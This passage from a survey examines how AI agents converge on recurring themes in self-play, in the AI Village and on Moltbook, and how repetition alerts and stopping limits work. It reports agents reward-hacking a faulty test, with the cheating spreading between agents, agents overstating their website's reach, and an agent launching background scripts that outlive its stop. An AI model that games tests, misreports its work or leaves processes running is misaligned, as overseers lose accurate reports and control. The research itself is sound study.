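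Interrupting a conversation would be a weaker test unless the researchers also removed the earlier messages. Two copies of a model might return to the theme of bliss after a question about bridges only because pages of mystical text were still in the prompt.

The explanations of content need different experiments:

- **Trained leaning.** Train one base model into two assistants that differ only in how warm and curious their example conversations are. Alexander's account predicts more bliss from the warmer one.
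- **Gaps in the character.** Vary the amount of fiction and philosophy about AI consciousness in pre-training, and keep post-training the same. The themes should change if the model fills the gaps from that writing.
- **Raw text prediction.** Run hundreds of conversations with the base model and with a checkpoint from each later stage, all in the same plain format. Late conversations should resemble the base model's if the copies are falling back to it.
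- **Set-up.** Use the same opening but tell each copy that its partner is a person, an AI, or nothing at all. Talk of AI should be rarest when the copies believe that they are talking to people.

Another test would be to apply the floor on the Assistant Axis. If departing from the assistant character causes the mysticism, the floor should remove the mystical ending but leave the opening talk of consciousness mostly intact.

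## Agents with tasks, tools and outside information

In most of the loops described so far, a model had little to read except its own text or another model's. A working agent also receives orders, error messages and replies from people, which usually keep it on task. The same themes still appear in working agents, mostly when the outside input stops or the goal is vague.

### The shop at night

In 2025, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs put a Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, which lasted several months and used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius found suppliers, set prices and took orders from staff, many of whom tried to trick it into bad deals. People checked its purchases, delivered the goods and stocked the shelves. Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager,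 an agent called Seymour Cash running on the same model, and a Slack channel where the two could discuss strategy.

Staff sometimes woke to find that the two agents, Claudius and Cash, had been chatting all night and had drifted into talk of "eternal transcendence". In the exchange Anthropic published, Cash announces an "ULTIMATE FINAL ACHIEVEMENT", and Claudius promises an "ultimate final response" that mostly repeats Cash's phrases.

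Overnight, with few customers, the arrangement was close to self-play. As in conversations between copies of Opus 4, each agent answered praise with bigger praise, and neither managed to stop. But in the same messages they also reported takings of $527 and an "infinite pipeline" of sales, so some of the subject matter still came from the job.

Anthropic gives one excerpt and doesn't report how many nights were like it. The episode and the 13% of audits in which Opus 4 reached its blissful state both show that the theme can appear even when agents have a job. Firmer prompting eventually stopped the overnight rambling.

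### Free weeks in the AI Village

The AI Village has run in public every weekday since April 2025. Its organiser, AI Digest, gives models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers their own computers, internet access and a shared group chat, and sets them a new goal every one to four weeks. Tekofsky writes in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that viewers could talk to the agents in the chat until the organisers closed it to the public in summer 2025. After that, the organisers stepped in mainly to set goals and help agents that were stuck. The Village began with four agents running for two hours a day. Kozobarich, who followed it as an outside observer, reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that it has since grown to 27 agents running for eight hours a day.

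Every so often, the organisers let the agents do what they like. These weeks are the nearest thing to a task-free run with real tools:

| Start | Organisers' request | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Do whatever you'd like | A 160-sentence science-fiction epic about "fertile voids", then plans for an event |
| August 2025 | Pursue whatever you'd like to | The number game 2048, a newsletter, and long records of supposed software bugs |
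| October 2025 | Choose a goal, but no documents, spreadsheets or bug reports | Computer-generated art, a news digest, and a bot to fetch NASA's picture of the day |
| December 2025 | Choose something entirely new | More catalogues of bugs, dashboards, and letters to people about AI consciousness |
| February 2026 | Choose something "new and different" | A timeline of the Village's history, a handbook, and essays on how agents coordinate |
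| June 2026 | "Surprise each other!" | Portraits, quizzes and poems about the Village's own agents |

The agents keep returning to two subjects, faults in their own computers and the Village itself. AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to* describes the first in August. In AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025), an organiser bans work on these faults in October because the agents had done so much of it, and points out that most of the "bugs" were their own misclicks. The projects that week were the most varied of the six, but Claude Opus 4.1 still wrote an AI ethics framework and a retrospective of the Village's first 190 days.

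The ban didn't apply in December, and the bugs returned. According to AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025), two Gemini models compiled an "Atlas of Friction", with entries such as "The Toast Blockade", until an organiser corrected them again. Opus 4.5 spent the week writing to people and to other copies of Claude about consciousness and identity, which fits how Claude models behave in self-play.

By February, the Village's past had become the agents' main subject. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) describes agents documenting 487 events from 325 days and Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing 52 essays with titles such as "The Forgetting Problem". The organisers' opening message may have prompted some of this, because it announced the retirement of the Village's longest-serving agent and listed its hours of service.

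The best comparison comes from June, when two groups of agents worked in separate chat rooms during the same week, as AI Digest's *Village Echoes* describes. Four agents had to organise a real event in San Francisco, with help from a human organiser. They chose a venue, planned the food, corrected a wrong address and tested their web pages, and 15 people came. The other eleven agents were told only to surprise each other. They described one another as animals and built a poem out of old chat messages. By the night of the event they had made a gallery of 253 web pages, many of them about the gallery itself or the countdown to the event, and one agent wrote that the Village had spent 432 days "becoming its own subject".

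The comparison isn't a fair experiment, since the rooms held different models and being told to "surprise each other" already directs the agents' attention to one another. All of the agents had internet access, but the eleven mostly used a tool that searches the Village's own history. Internet access therefore did little to broaden their subjects when nothing required them to use it.

The record has other weaknesses. Claude models wrote the summaries. AI Digest warns that these summaries may contain mistakes, and they may also give more space to the kind of writing that Claude models produce. The Village also runs only one copy of each model, with one continuous memory, which Tekofsky notes makes it hard to separate a model's tendencies from its history. During a contest to sell merchandise, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded repeated interface errors in its memory and then expected the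 next misclick to be a bug too, which looks like lock-in. Gemini 3 Pro made the same mistake with a separate memory, which suggests a shared tendency, although it could have picked up the idea from the chat.

### When agents leave the goal behind

Goal drift is an agent's departure from an assigned goal over a long run. Unlike thematic convergence, it requires an assigned goal and need not lead to the same topic in every run. For example, an agent assigned to sell T-shirts might drift into chess in one run and gardening in the next. An agent with no task can still show thematic convergence if it always ends up writing about memory.

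The two overlap when agents abandon different goals for the same activity. In the Village, o3 and GPT-5 repeatedly dropped their goals to work on spreadsheets, sometimes for weeks. Tekofsky reports that GPT-5.2 hasn't done this, so the behavior may already be fading.

Agents can also drift from a goal while staying on topic. Kozobarich describes a brainstorming session in which Gemini 2.5 suggested a scavenger hunt for people. Within five minutes, the agents had added buried time capsules, environmental sensors, a schedule across 24 time zones and a plan for analysing the data. Each addition made sense given the one before, and the agents praised every one. Kozobarich compares this to an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall, whose agents had to write a constitution and then use it to recommend policies. The constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent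 more time debating procedure than making policy. Embedding distance would probably miss this kind of drift, because the text stays close to the assigned topic.

A controlled test would hold the model and its instructions fixed and change only the circumstances. *MicroVerse* (2026) does something like this to study identity, tracking how agents' descriptions of themselves change. It places 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated world where water can be cheap or expensive. Each agent's starting profile, which falls somewhere between helpful and ruthless, is the same in every condition. The main pilot had nine runs of up to 300 steps, enough to try out the method but too few for general conclusions about drift.

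*The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites work in which agents on Moltbook drifted from their assigned roles towards behaviour typical of their training data. If agents with different roles all drifted that way, they would also be converging. The largest study of how Moltbook agents change doesn't find this.

### What Moltbook's agents post

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a social network for AI agents. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, a program that prompts an agent every few hours to read the site and decide whether to post. Owners write a file describing their agent's personality and can tell the agent to post at any time.

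*What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 361,605 posts from the first 23 days. Topics in which agents discuss their own identity, abilities or experiences made up 10.4% of all topics but 21.3% of posts. Most posts (62.9%) were about the outside world, and in economics and finance only 5.2% were about the agents themselves.

It's hard to know whether 21.3% is high, because people on social media also write about themselves. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) calls the lack of a human comparison its most important gap. It also found that a few accounts made a disproportionate share of the claims about identity. The most active account posted 6,384 times in 15 days, so a few accounts can easily distort any percentage of posts.

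Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for change over time. They averaged the embeddings of each day's posts and found that, after the first few days, these daily averages were almost identical. Individual posts stayed quite different from one another. The first result sounds like convergence but mostly reflects averaging. Suppose every day has $N$ posts from the same unchanging mix of subjects, and two random posts have an average similarity of $p$. The similarity between two daily averages is then roughly

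$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)/N}$$

With $p = 0.1$, this gives 0.53 for ten posts a day and 0.999 for 10,000. A large feed will therefore have nearly identical daily averages even if its posts are varied, and part of the early rise may reflect the growing number of posts.

The results for individual agents are more informative. Li and Zhou's team compared the first and second halves of each agent's posts, for agents with at least ten. Most agents' posts changed only modestly and in no common direction, and they were as likely to move away from the site's average as towards it. Neither receiving upvotes nor commenting on another agent's post measurably changed what an agent wrote next. Moltbook agents seem to keep writing roughly what their model and instructions lead them to write. Partners in Ko and Geiping's debates did influence each other, but a debater replies to the same partner for 20 turns,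 while a Moltbook agent reads a few posts and then goes inactive.

*Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) detected changes on Moltbook over two months of repeated sampling, including in how concentrated the vocabulary was. Nobody controls which agents join or what their owners ask for, so these changes need not come from the agents themselves.

### Who wrote the posts about consciousness?

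Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents claimed to be conscious, founded a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism and denounced humanity. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) uses the timing of posts to argue that people were behind nearly all of this. An agent on OpenClaw's schedule should post at regular intervals, whereas an agent prompted by a person posts at irregular times. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li classified accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

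Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. The earliest posts on consciousness and Crustafarianism both came from irregular accounts. A security breach then shut the site for 44 hours, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. The share of posts about consciousness fell from 10.2% before the shutdown to 4.0% after it.

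Irregular timing is weak evidence of a human author, however. *Autoreflection* (2026) points out that an agent may also post off schedule because another agent mentioned it, a request failed and was retried, or its owner closed a laptop. Agents can also wake up and decide not to post. If an agent posts on a random share $q$ of its wake-ups, the ratio is $\sqrt{1-q}$. An agent that posts one time in four scores 0.87 and falls into the ambiguous group, even though no person was involved. It would have to post on more than three quarters of its wake-ups to count as autonomous, so 15.3% is probably too low. But skipping alone never pushes the ratio above 1, so it can't explain the 54.8%.

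The shutdown is weaker evidence than it seems. Ning Li writes in one place that human-operated agents came back first, but in another that agents on a schedule resumed before their owners re-engaged. The drop in consciousness posts may also have other causes, since promotional posts surged after the restart and would have reduced every other subject's share.

An owner can trigger a post without choosing its subject. The timing would look the same whether the owner said "post something" or "post that you are conscious." The site's own instruction file suggested some subjects, including life as an AI, but only 1.37% of posts matched that suggestion. Dube and colleagues, who inspected the OpenClaw software, attribute most of what agents write to their personality files, their instructions and the contents of the context window. The public data don't show how much each of these contributes to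 the talk about consciousness. The Claude agents in the small imitation of Moltbook described earlier had no owners, yet they reached the subject after about 20 turns. Owners therefore aren't necessary for the theme, though they may have made it famous.

Owners also supply material by giving agents jobs. When Lai and colleagues asked agents what set their posts apart, one wrote that its operational work gave it "concrete failure modes" that most philosophical posts lack. Another used Moltbook for things it couldn't put "in a tourism post about a noodle shop".

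### Two developers' informal tests

A simple way to open a loop is to add new text at regular intervals. Strix, an assistant built on Claude Opus 4.5 that wakes every two hours, seemed to stay varied even when its developer was away. This led to a series of tests on other models in December 2025, and Strix wrote up the tests itself. They are one developer's informal tests, with few runs and no error bars.

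GPT-4o mini received the prompt "Follow your curiosity. There's no wrong answer." and ran for 30 cycles. With no further input, its "collapse fraction", a measure of repetition, was 47%. Regular reminders of an invented identity lowered this to 34% and worked better than timestamps or descriptions of the weather. But in the next test, reminders of two other identities, one 651 lines long and the other four, gave 47–49%, no improvement on running without further input. Both runs became philosophical, but in different ways. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, had about the same low repetition whether it was reminded every ten cycles, every 20 cycles or never.

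The tests therefore don't show that regular input prevents narrowing. The score counts shared words, so it misses ideas repeated in different words. An identity reminder also adds no new information, which makes it more like a standing instruction than a customer's question. It seems to affect which topics a run moves toward more than whether it narrows. Unrelated passages in the group simulations also had only a temporary effect.

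In *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, Ou (2026) studied a setting closer to real work, in which a team of four agents developed a piece of software for a week. One agent proposed features, one wrote the code, one tested it and one kept the documentation. The agents never stopped working, but even with tools and tests, they were reduced to the trivial work of renaming variables and adjusting log formats. They never questioned the original design.

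Ou also ran single agents for 42 cycles on an empty computer with no goal. Claude built Conway's Game of Life after every restart, and OpenAI's Codex built a to-do list. Ou doesn't say how many restarts there were, but the Game of Life also appeared in Szeider's runs and in the free-time sessions with tools, so Claude's tendency to build it seems fairly robust.

### Ten thousand agents and one theorem

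Models can produce something new without a person steering every step, although the group simulations might suggest that models left to themselves soon run out of anything new. In September 2026, Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, though OpenAI and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster dispute the credit for the method. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. The group wasn't entirely closed, because people chose the problem.

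A fixed target gives agents a reason to drop an idea. When agents are proving a theorem, an idea has to help the proof, however interesting it is, whereas in a task-free loop a message only has to follow from the previous one, which almost any message can do. A proof also has an end, so the agents don't have to fill the remaining turns with farewells.

A proof checker supplies information that doesn't come from a language model. The program accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and results already proved, so it rejects a step with a gap however confidently an agent restates it. Once the checker accepts an intermediate result, other agents can build on it without relying on anyone's summary.

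Neither a checker nor a target is enough by itself. A checker would accept an endless list of true but pointless theorems, much as Ou's team kept producing working code that nobody needed. The agents in the AI Village had a target, reducing global poverty, but no checker. They built a website to help people find benefits. Kozobarich describes how the charity Heifer International sent them a polite rejection, which they saved in memory as evidence that the site was useful. Nothing in the loop could reject this claim, and each version built on the one before. By the end of the campaign, the agents were telling people that Heifer's teams used the site to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

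AlphaProof's success is compatible with the simulations by Kong and colleagues, which measured the range of subjects. A system that writes only proofs would probably look very narrow by that measure. When Kong and colleagues rewarded a model only for being different, it learned to write gibberish, which a proof checker would have rejected.

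## What convergence means for agents running without oversight

Convergence matters in practice mainly when an agent keeps running and nobody reads its output. The two shop agents' overnight chatter did little harm, but similar behavior could waste money, narrow a search or make many agents fail at once. Some of these consequences have good experimental support, while others are still plausible guesses.

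### Wasted cycles

An agent that has finished its task or got stuck may keep calling the model, which costs money. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could repeat costly steps without an effective limit. It confirmed 68 such faults in 47 projects, or about 0.7%. These are risks in the code rather than observed failures. The scan can't detect an agent that stays within its limits but makes no progress, so it provides little evidence about thematic convergence.

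Agents left running for days can cost little. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers deliberately got two agents to relay each other's messages, and the conversation continued for at least nine days. It used about 60,000 tokens, which would fit in one current context window. An agent that called a large model every minute would cost far more.

The evidence that agents return to their usual themes when a job ends is weaker. Szeider's agents never had a job to finish, and the best support comes from informal observations of the shop at night and of the AI Village during its free weeks.

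### Narrower search in automated research

In one kind of automated research, an agent edits a program, runs it, and keeps the edit if a score improves. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran such loops for 500 iterations on four machine-learning tasks in *Beneath the Diff*. The edited lines of code remained as varied as before, but the number of different kinds of edit fell by 50% to 70%, even though an outside score determined which edits were kept.

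By iteration 300, the average gain on the agent's own score was 2.0 to 2.6 times the gain on separate tests. He and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, meaning that the edits raised the score more than they improved the system. That is probably part of the explanation, but the separate tests also measured somewhat different skills, so even a real improvement would probably have carried over only partly. For example, one loop tuned a model on school arithmetic problems, and one of the separate tests used science questions.

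In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) used five agent frameworks and five models to generate 219,655 research ideas, each from five recent papers. The average embedding distance between ideas in the same research area was 0.554, compared with 0.599 for human papers. The ideas were closer together than the human papers for every framework and every model, and in every field except mathematics.

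The ideas also stayed closer to the five starting papers than later human papers did (0.322 compared with 0.410). Part of this gap comes from how the comparison was set up. The agents read all five papers, while a human paper had to cite only one of them to count as a successor, so it could be far from the other four.

Developers may be able to reduce the narrowing. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), training a small model widened the range of research approaches in its proposals by the equivalent of about 1.4 approaches out of seven. Kong and colleagues say their results are a reason for caution about relying on closed groups of models for major discoveries, but don't show that such groups can't make them. They also point out that text from these groups may have lost variety before anyone trains a new model on it.

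Overall, there is good evidence that automated research explores a narrower range, but weaker evidence that this leads to worse results.

### Many copies making the same choice

Someone who runs a hundred copies of a model might hope for a hundred different attempts. Suppose that each copy independently picks one of three themes, with chances of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Two copies then pick the same theme with probability $0.6^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.44$. The effective number of themes is the number of equally likely themes that would give the same chance of a match:

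$$\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2} = \frac{1}{0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04} \approx 2.3$$

The number of copies doesn't appear in the formula, so the answer is 2.3 whether there are ten copies or ten thousand. (A count based on entropy, like the Vendi Score, would give 2.6 because it gives more weight to the rarer themes.) Extra copies help find a rare theme, but slowly. If each copy has a 1% chance of picking it, 69 copies are needed for an even chance that at least one will.

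Real agents can make very similar choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started building a game at the same time. Eighteen of them chose the name "mvp-game-loop" for their branch, which is a separate line of work on the shared code. Even if the other twelve all chose different names, the effective number of names was only 2.7. In a writing workshop with no set subject, agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each make something impressive, over half built either compilers or ray tracers, which draw scenes by simulating light.

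Similarity among agents makes their failures happen together, though it need not make the average result worse. Suppose there are ten ways to do a job and one has a hidden fault. If 100 agents spread evenly over the ten, ten fail. If all 100 choose the same way, and it is equally likely to be any of the ten, there is a 90% chance that none fail and a 10% chance that they all do.

Agents that make identical choices can also overload a resource they share. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity and set up programs that retried 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

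These examples are striking, but most of the experiments have no reported rates, and there is no matching group of people for comparison. Anthropic also expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models.

Identical copies can also spread out if they have a way to divide the work. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt and a shared forum, and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. The agents specialised in different kinds of flaw. With Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws. Separate agents that Anthropic had assigned to fixed parts of the code found 21, including 12 that the forum group also found. The totals aren't directly comparable, because the forum group used about four times as many tokens and could search more widely.

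### When agents copy a practice

A shared forum or record can also spread bad habits such as reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, most of them running on GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Under the rules, agents could not tailor their code to the test and had to report any task they couldn't complete. Agents counted as cheating if they passed the faulty test by breaking these rules, for example by making the program return the wrong answer the test expected.

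| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No work by other agents | 7% |
| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. But the main result is very large and appeared in every OpenAI model tested and in two open models. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

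Vaid then placed one cheating agent in networks of 256, where each agent could see the previous work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Part of that gap may exist because neighbours were probably working on the same problem, and a tempting problem would lead both to cheat without either influencing the other. The experiments that changed only the record are better evidence of copying.

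Agents can behave alike because they copy a neighbour or because they share a disposition. The 18 agents that chose the branch name "mvp-game-loop" would probably have done so if they had never been connected, whereas Vaid's agents seldom cheated until they saw another agent do it. Cutting the links between agents would stop the cheating from spreading but wouldn't change the branch names. Those might vary if the agents ran on different models, though cheating could still spread between them.

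The two processes can also combine. If each agent had an independent 7% chance of cheating unprompted, a team of 16 would have a 69% chance of containing at least one cheater for the others to copy. In real incidents, it is hard to tell how much each process contributed. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that used a message board to share ways to cheat. They would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

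Vaid's results are about practices, and themes may not spread as easily. The cheat passed a test that no honest solution could pass, an advantage that a message about consciousness lacks. On Moltbook, commenting on another agent's post had no measurable effect on what the commenting agent wrote next.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) used repeated selection to deliberately develop messages that agents would adopt and pass on. Agents with no task or defined role were more susceptible than busy ones. The messages tended to acquire language about consciousness, persistence and resonance, whatever idea they carried. However, a language model wrote the variants and may have supplied that language. Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the risk "real but currently limited", partly because a short warning in the agents' instructions prevented nearly all the spread.

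### What tests of single answers miss

Vaid's agents cheated 7% of the time when tested one at a time, and a developer who saw only that result might have judged the model fairly safe. The same model cheated 94% of the time once it could see an accepted cheat. Testing a single reply can also miss the effects of repetition. In the telephone game that Perez and colleagues ran, the first reply was often a poor guide to the last.

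This is one of the better-supported consequences. Not every test has to run for a thousand rounds, though, because the early part of a run often predicted the later part fairly well. Vaid recommends letting agents see each other's graded work during testing, which would take little extra time. A few 50-step runs with no task would also reveal most of the habits described so far, but not a theme that takes hundreds of cycles to appear.

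### Text that misleads its readers

A recurring theme shows what the model tends to write when nothing else determines the subject. A month of writing about memory and continuity in a forgotten agent's log therefore doesn't show that the agent wants to survive. Evidence of such a goal would have to come from what the agent does, and it is still disputed whether the themes reflect preferences at all.

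Asking a model to interpret the log doesn't settle what it means. When Szeider had six models rate the same histories for conscious experience, their scores had a correlation of only 0.23, and one history received scores from 1 to 9. Szeider attributes the philosophical writing to patterns in training data and warns against treating it as a sign of self-awareness.

The subject an agent chooses in its free time is weak evidence about its goals, even when that subject is as reassuringly dull as project plans. Agents that settle on the same theme have not necessarily coordinated, since copies of one model can arrive at it separately.

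### When convergence is useful

Many jobs are supposed to converge. An agent that proofreads a contract should make fewer changes on each pass and eventually stop. An agent that repeatedly improves a design should also settle on one version, unless the design was poor to begin with.

Similar behaviour across copies can also improve safety. For example, 84 Claude Opus 5.5 agents chose to report the faulty test, and more variety in that choice would be undesirable.

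Convergence also makes agents easier to predict. Ko and Geiping conclude that conversations between models are partly predictable from where each model ends up when it talks to itself. An operator could use such a pattern as a baseline. If a model's idle runs nearly always end in to-do lists, a run that ends in network scans is unusual enough to investigate.

Convergence often doesn't matter. An agent with no tools and a small budget does no harm by writing a few dozen poems about stillness.

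### Alerts for repetition

Szeider's system compared the embeddings of an agent's reflections across cycles. It classed a cosine similarity above 70% as moderate and one above 80% as high. In either case, the agent received an alert but could continue anyway. The alert rarely went off in ten cycles, so there is little evidence about whether it works.

If an agent wakes every 30 minutes, an alert sent to a person after five similar cycles in a row will catch a stuck agent in 2.5 hours. The main drawback is false alarms. If each cycle of normal work has an independent 30% chance of counting as similar, five in a row will occur by chance about once every 12 days. If the agent is polishing a single document and the chance is 60%, a false alarm will occur about every 15 hours. A setting that suits an exploring agent can therefore be useless when the agent is refining existing work.

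Such an alert can also miss convergence, because an agent that alternates between memory and poetry may never produce two similar cycles in a row. Developers also have to set the thresholds again for each embedding model.

Exact repetition is easier to detect than a recurring theme. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a detector that recognises identical tool calls within three repetitions, which its developers added because simple step counts had missed them. In *RADAgent* (2026), a system for analysing DNA-sequencing data, a detector responded to repeated calls by telling the model to summarise and finish. It intervened 14 times and ended the loop in 12 cases, while the other two continued until they reached a fixed limit on calls. These results suggest that detectors can help when an agent repeats the same call, but they don't show that a reminder would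 move an agent away from a recurring theme.

### Resets, new material and other models

Clearing an agent's context removes much of what it has picked up. In one of Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%.

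Resetting an agent also erases useful work, and it can't remove a disposition. In Ou's informal test, Claude built the Game of Life again after every restart. Stored files can also bring the old material back. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that ideas survived resets best when agents had written them into a file that the program loads into every prompt.

Giving agents new material from outside has had mixed results. Unrelated passages had only a temporary effect in the simulations by Kong and colleagues, and internet access did little for the Village agents that were told to surprise each other. Input seems to work better when the agent has to respond to it, as with a customer's order, but the evidence for this is observational. This approach also requires somebody to keep supplying work.

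Mixing models adds a little variety. In Tang and Yang's study, the average distance between ideas from different models was 0.570, which closes only about a third of the gap between the agents' overall figure and the human one. A mixed pool would gain less because it also contains pairs of ideas from the same model. Running several models is also more complicated, and a dominant model may make the others' output more like its own, as Claude Haiku did in the debates. None of the 13 changes that Kong and colleagues tried, including mixed groups, reliably widened the range of coherent text.

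### Checks and limits

He and colleagues had more success combining three measures. Their program favoured neglected kinds of edit, rejected proposals too similar to recent ones, and compared the agent's score with its score on a separate test every ten iterations. If the two scores had moved too far apart, the program went back to an earlier version. Together, these measures reduced the loss of variety by 69.1% and hardly slowed progress on the agent's own score. The method needs a trustworthy second test, though, and a loop can start to overfit that one as well, so He and colleagues kept a third test that the loop never used.

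A bad check can be worse than no check. In Vaid's main experiments, an automatic check labelled the cheats as accepted. After a warning from an honest agent, 20% of agents still cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it had already been accepted. The AI reviewer was far more accurate and approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, where other agents could copy it. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. Removing rejected cheats from the record might also help, but Vaid hasn't tested that.

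Stopping rules are the simplest remedy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends ending a run when the goal is verified, after a fixed number of steps (typically 20 to 50), when the budget runs out, when several steps bring no progress, or after an error the agent can't fix. An agent without a task has no goal to verify, so the limits on steps and budget matter most. Letting the agent stop by itself can also work. When copies of Claude Opus 4 had the option to leave, they usually did so before the mystical phase.

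A low limit will cut off some useful long runs, and a limit in the wrong place has no effect. Hou and colleagues found that developers sometimes leave out the limits that their frameworks provide, or attach them to a part of the program outside the loop. Agents can also start processes that keep running after the agents stop. In *Agents of Chaos*, when someone tried to make one agent loop, it launched two background scripts with no stopping condition and declared "Setup Complete!" A limit on the agent's own steps would not have stopped either script.
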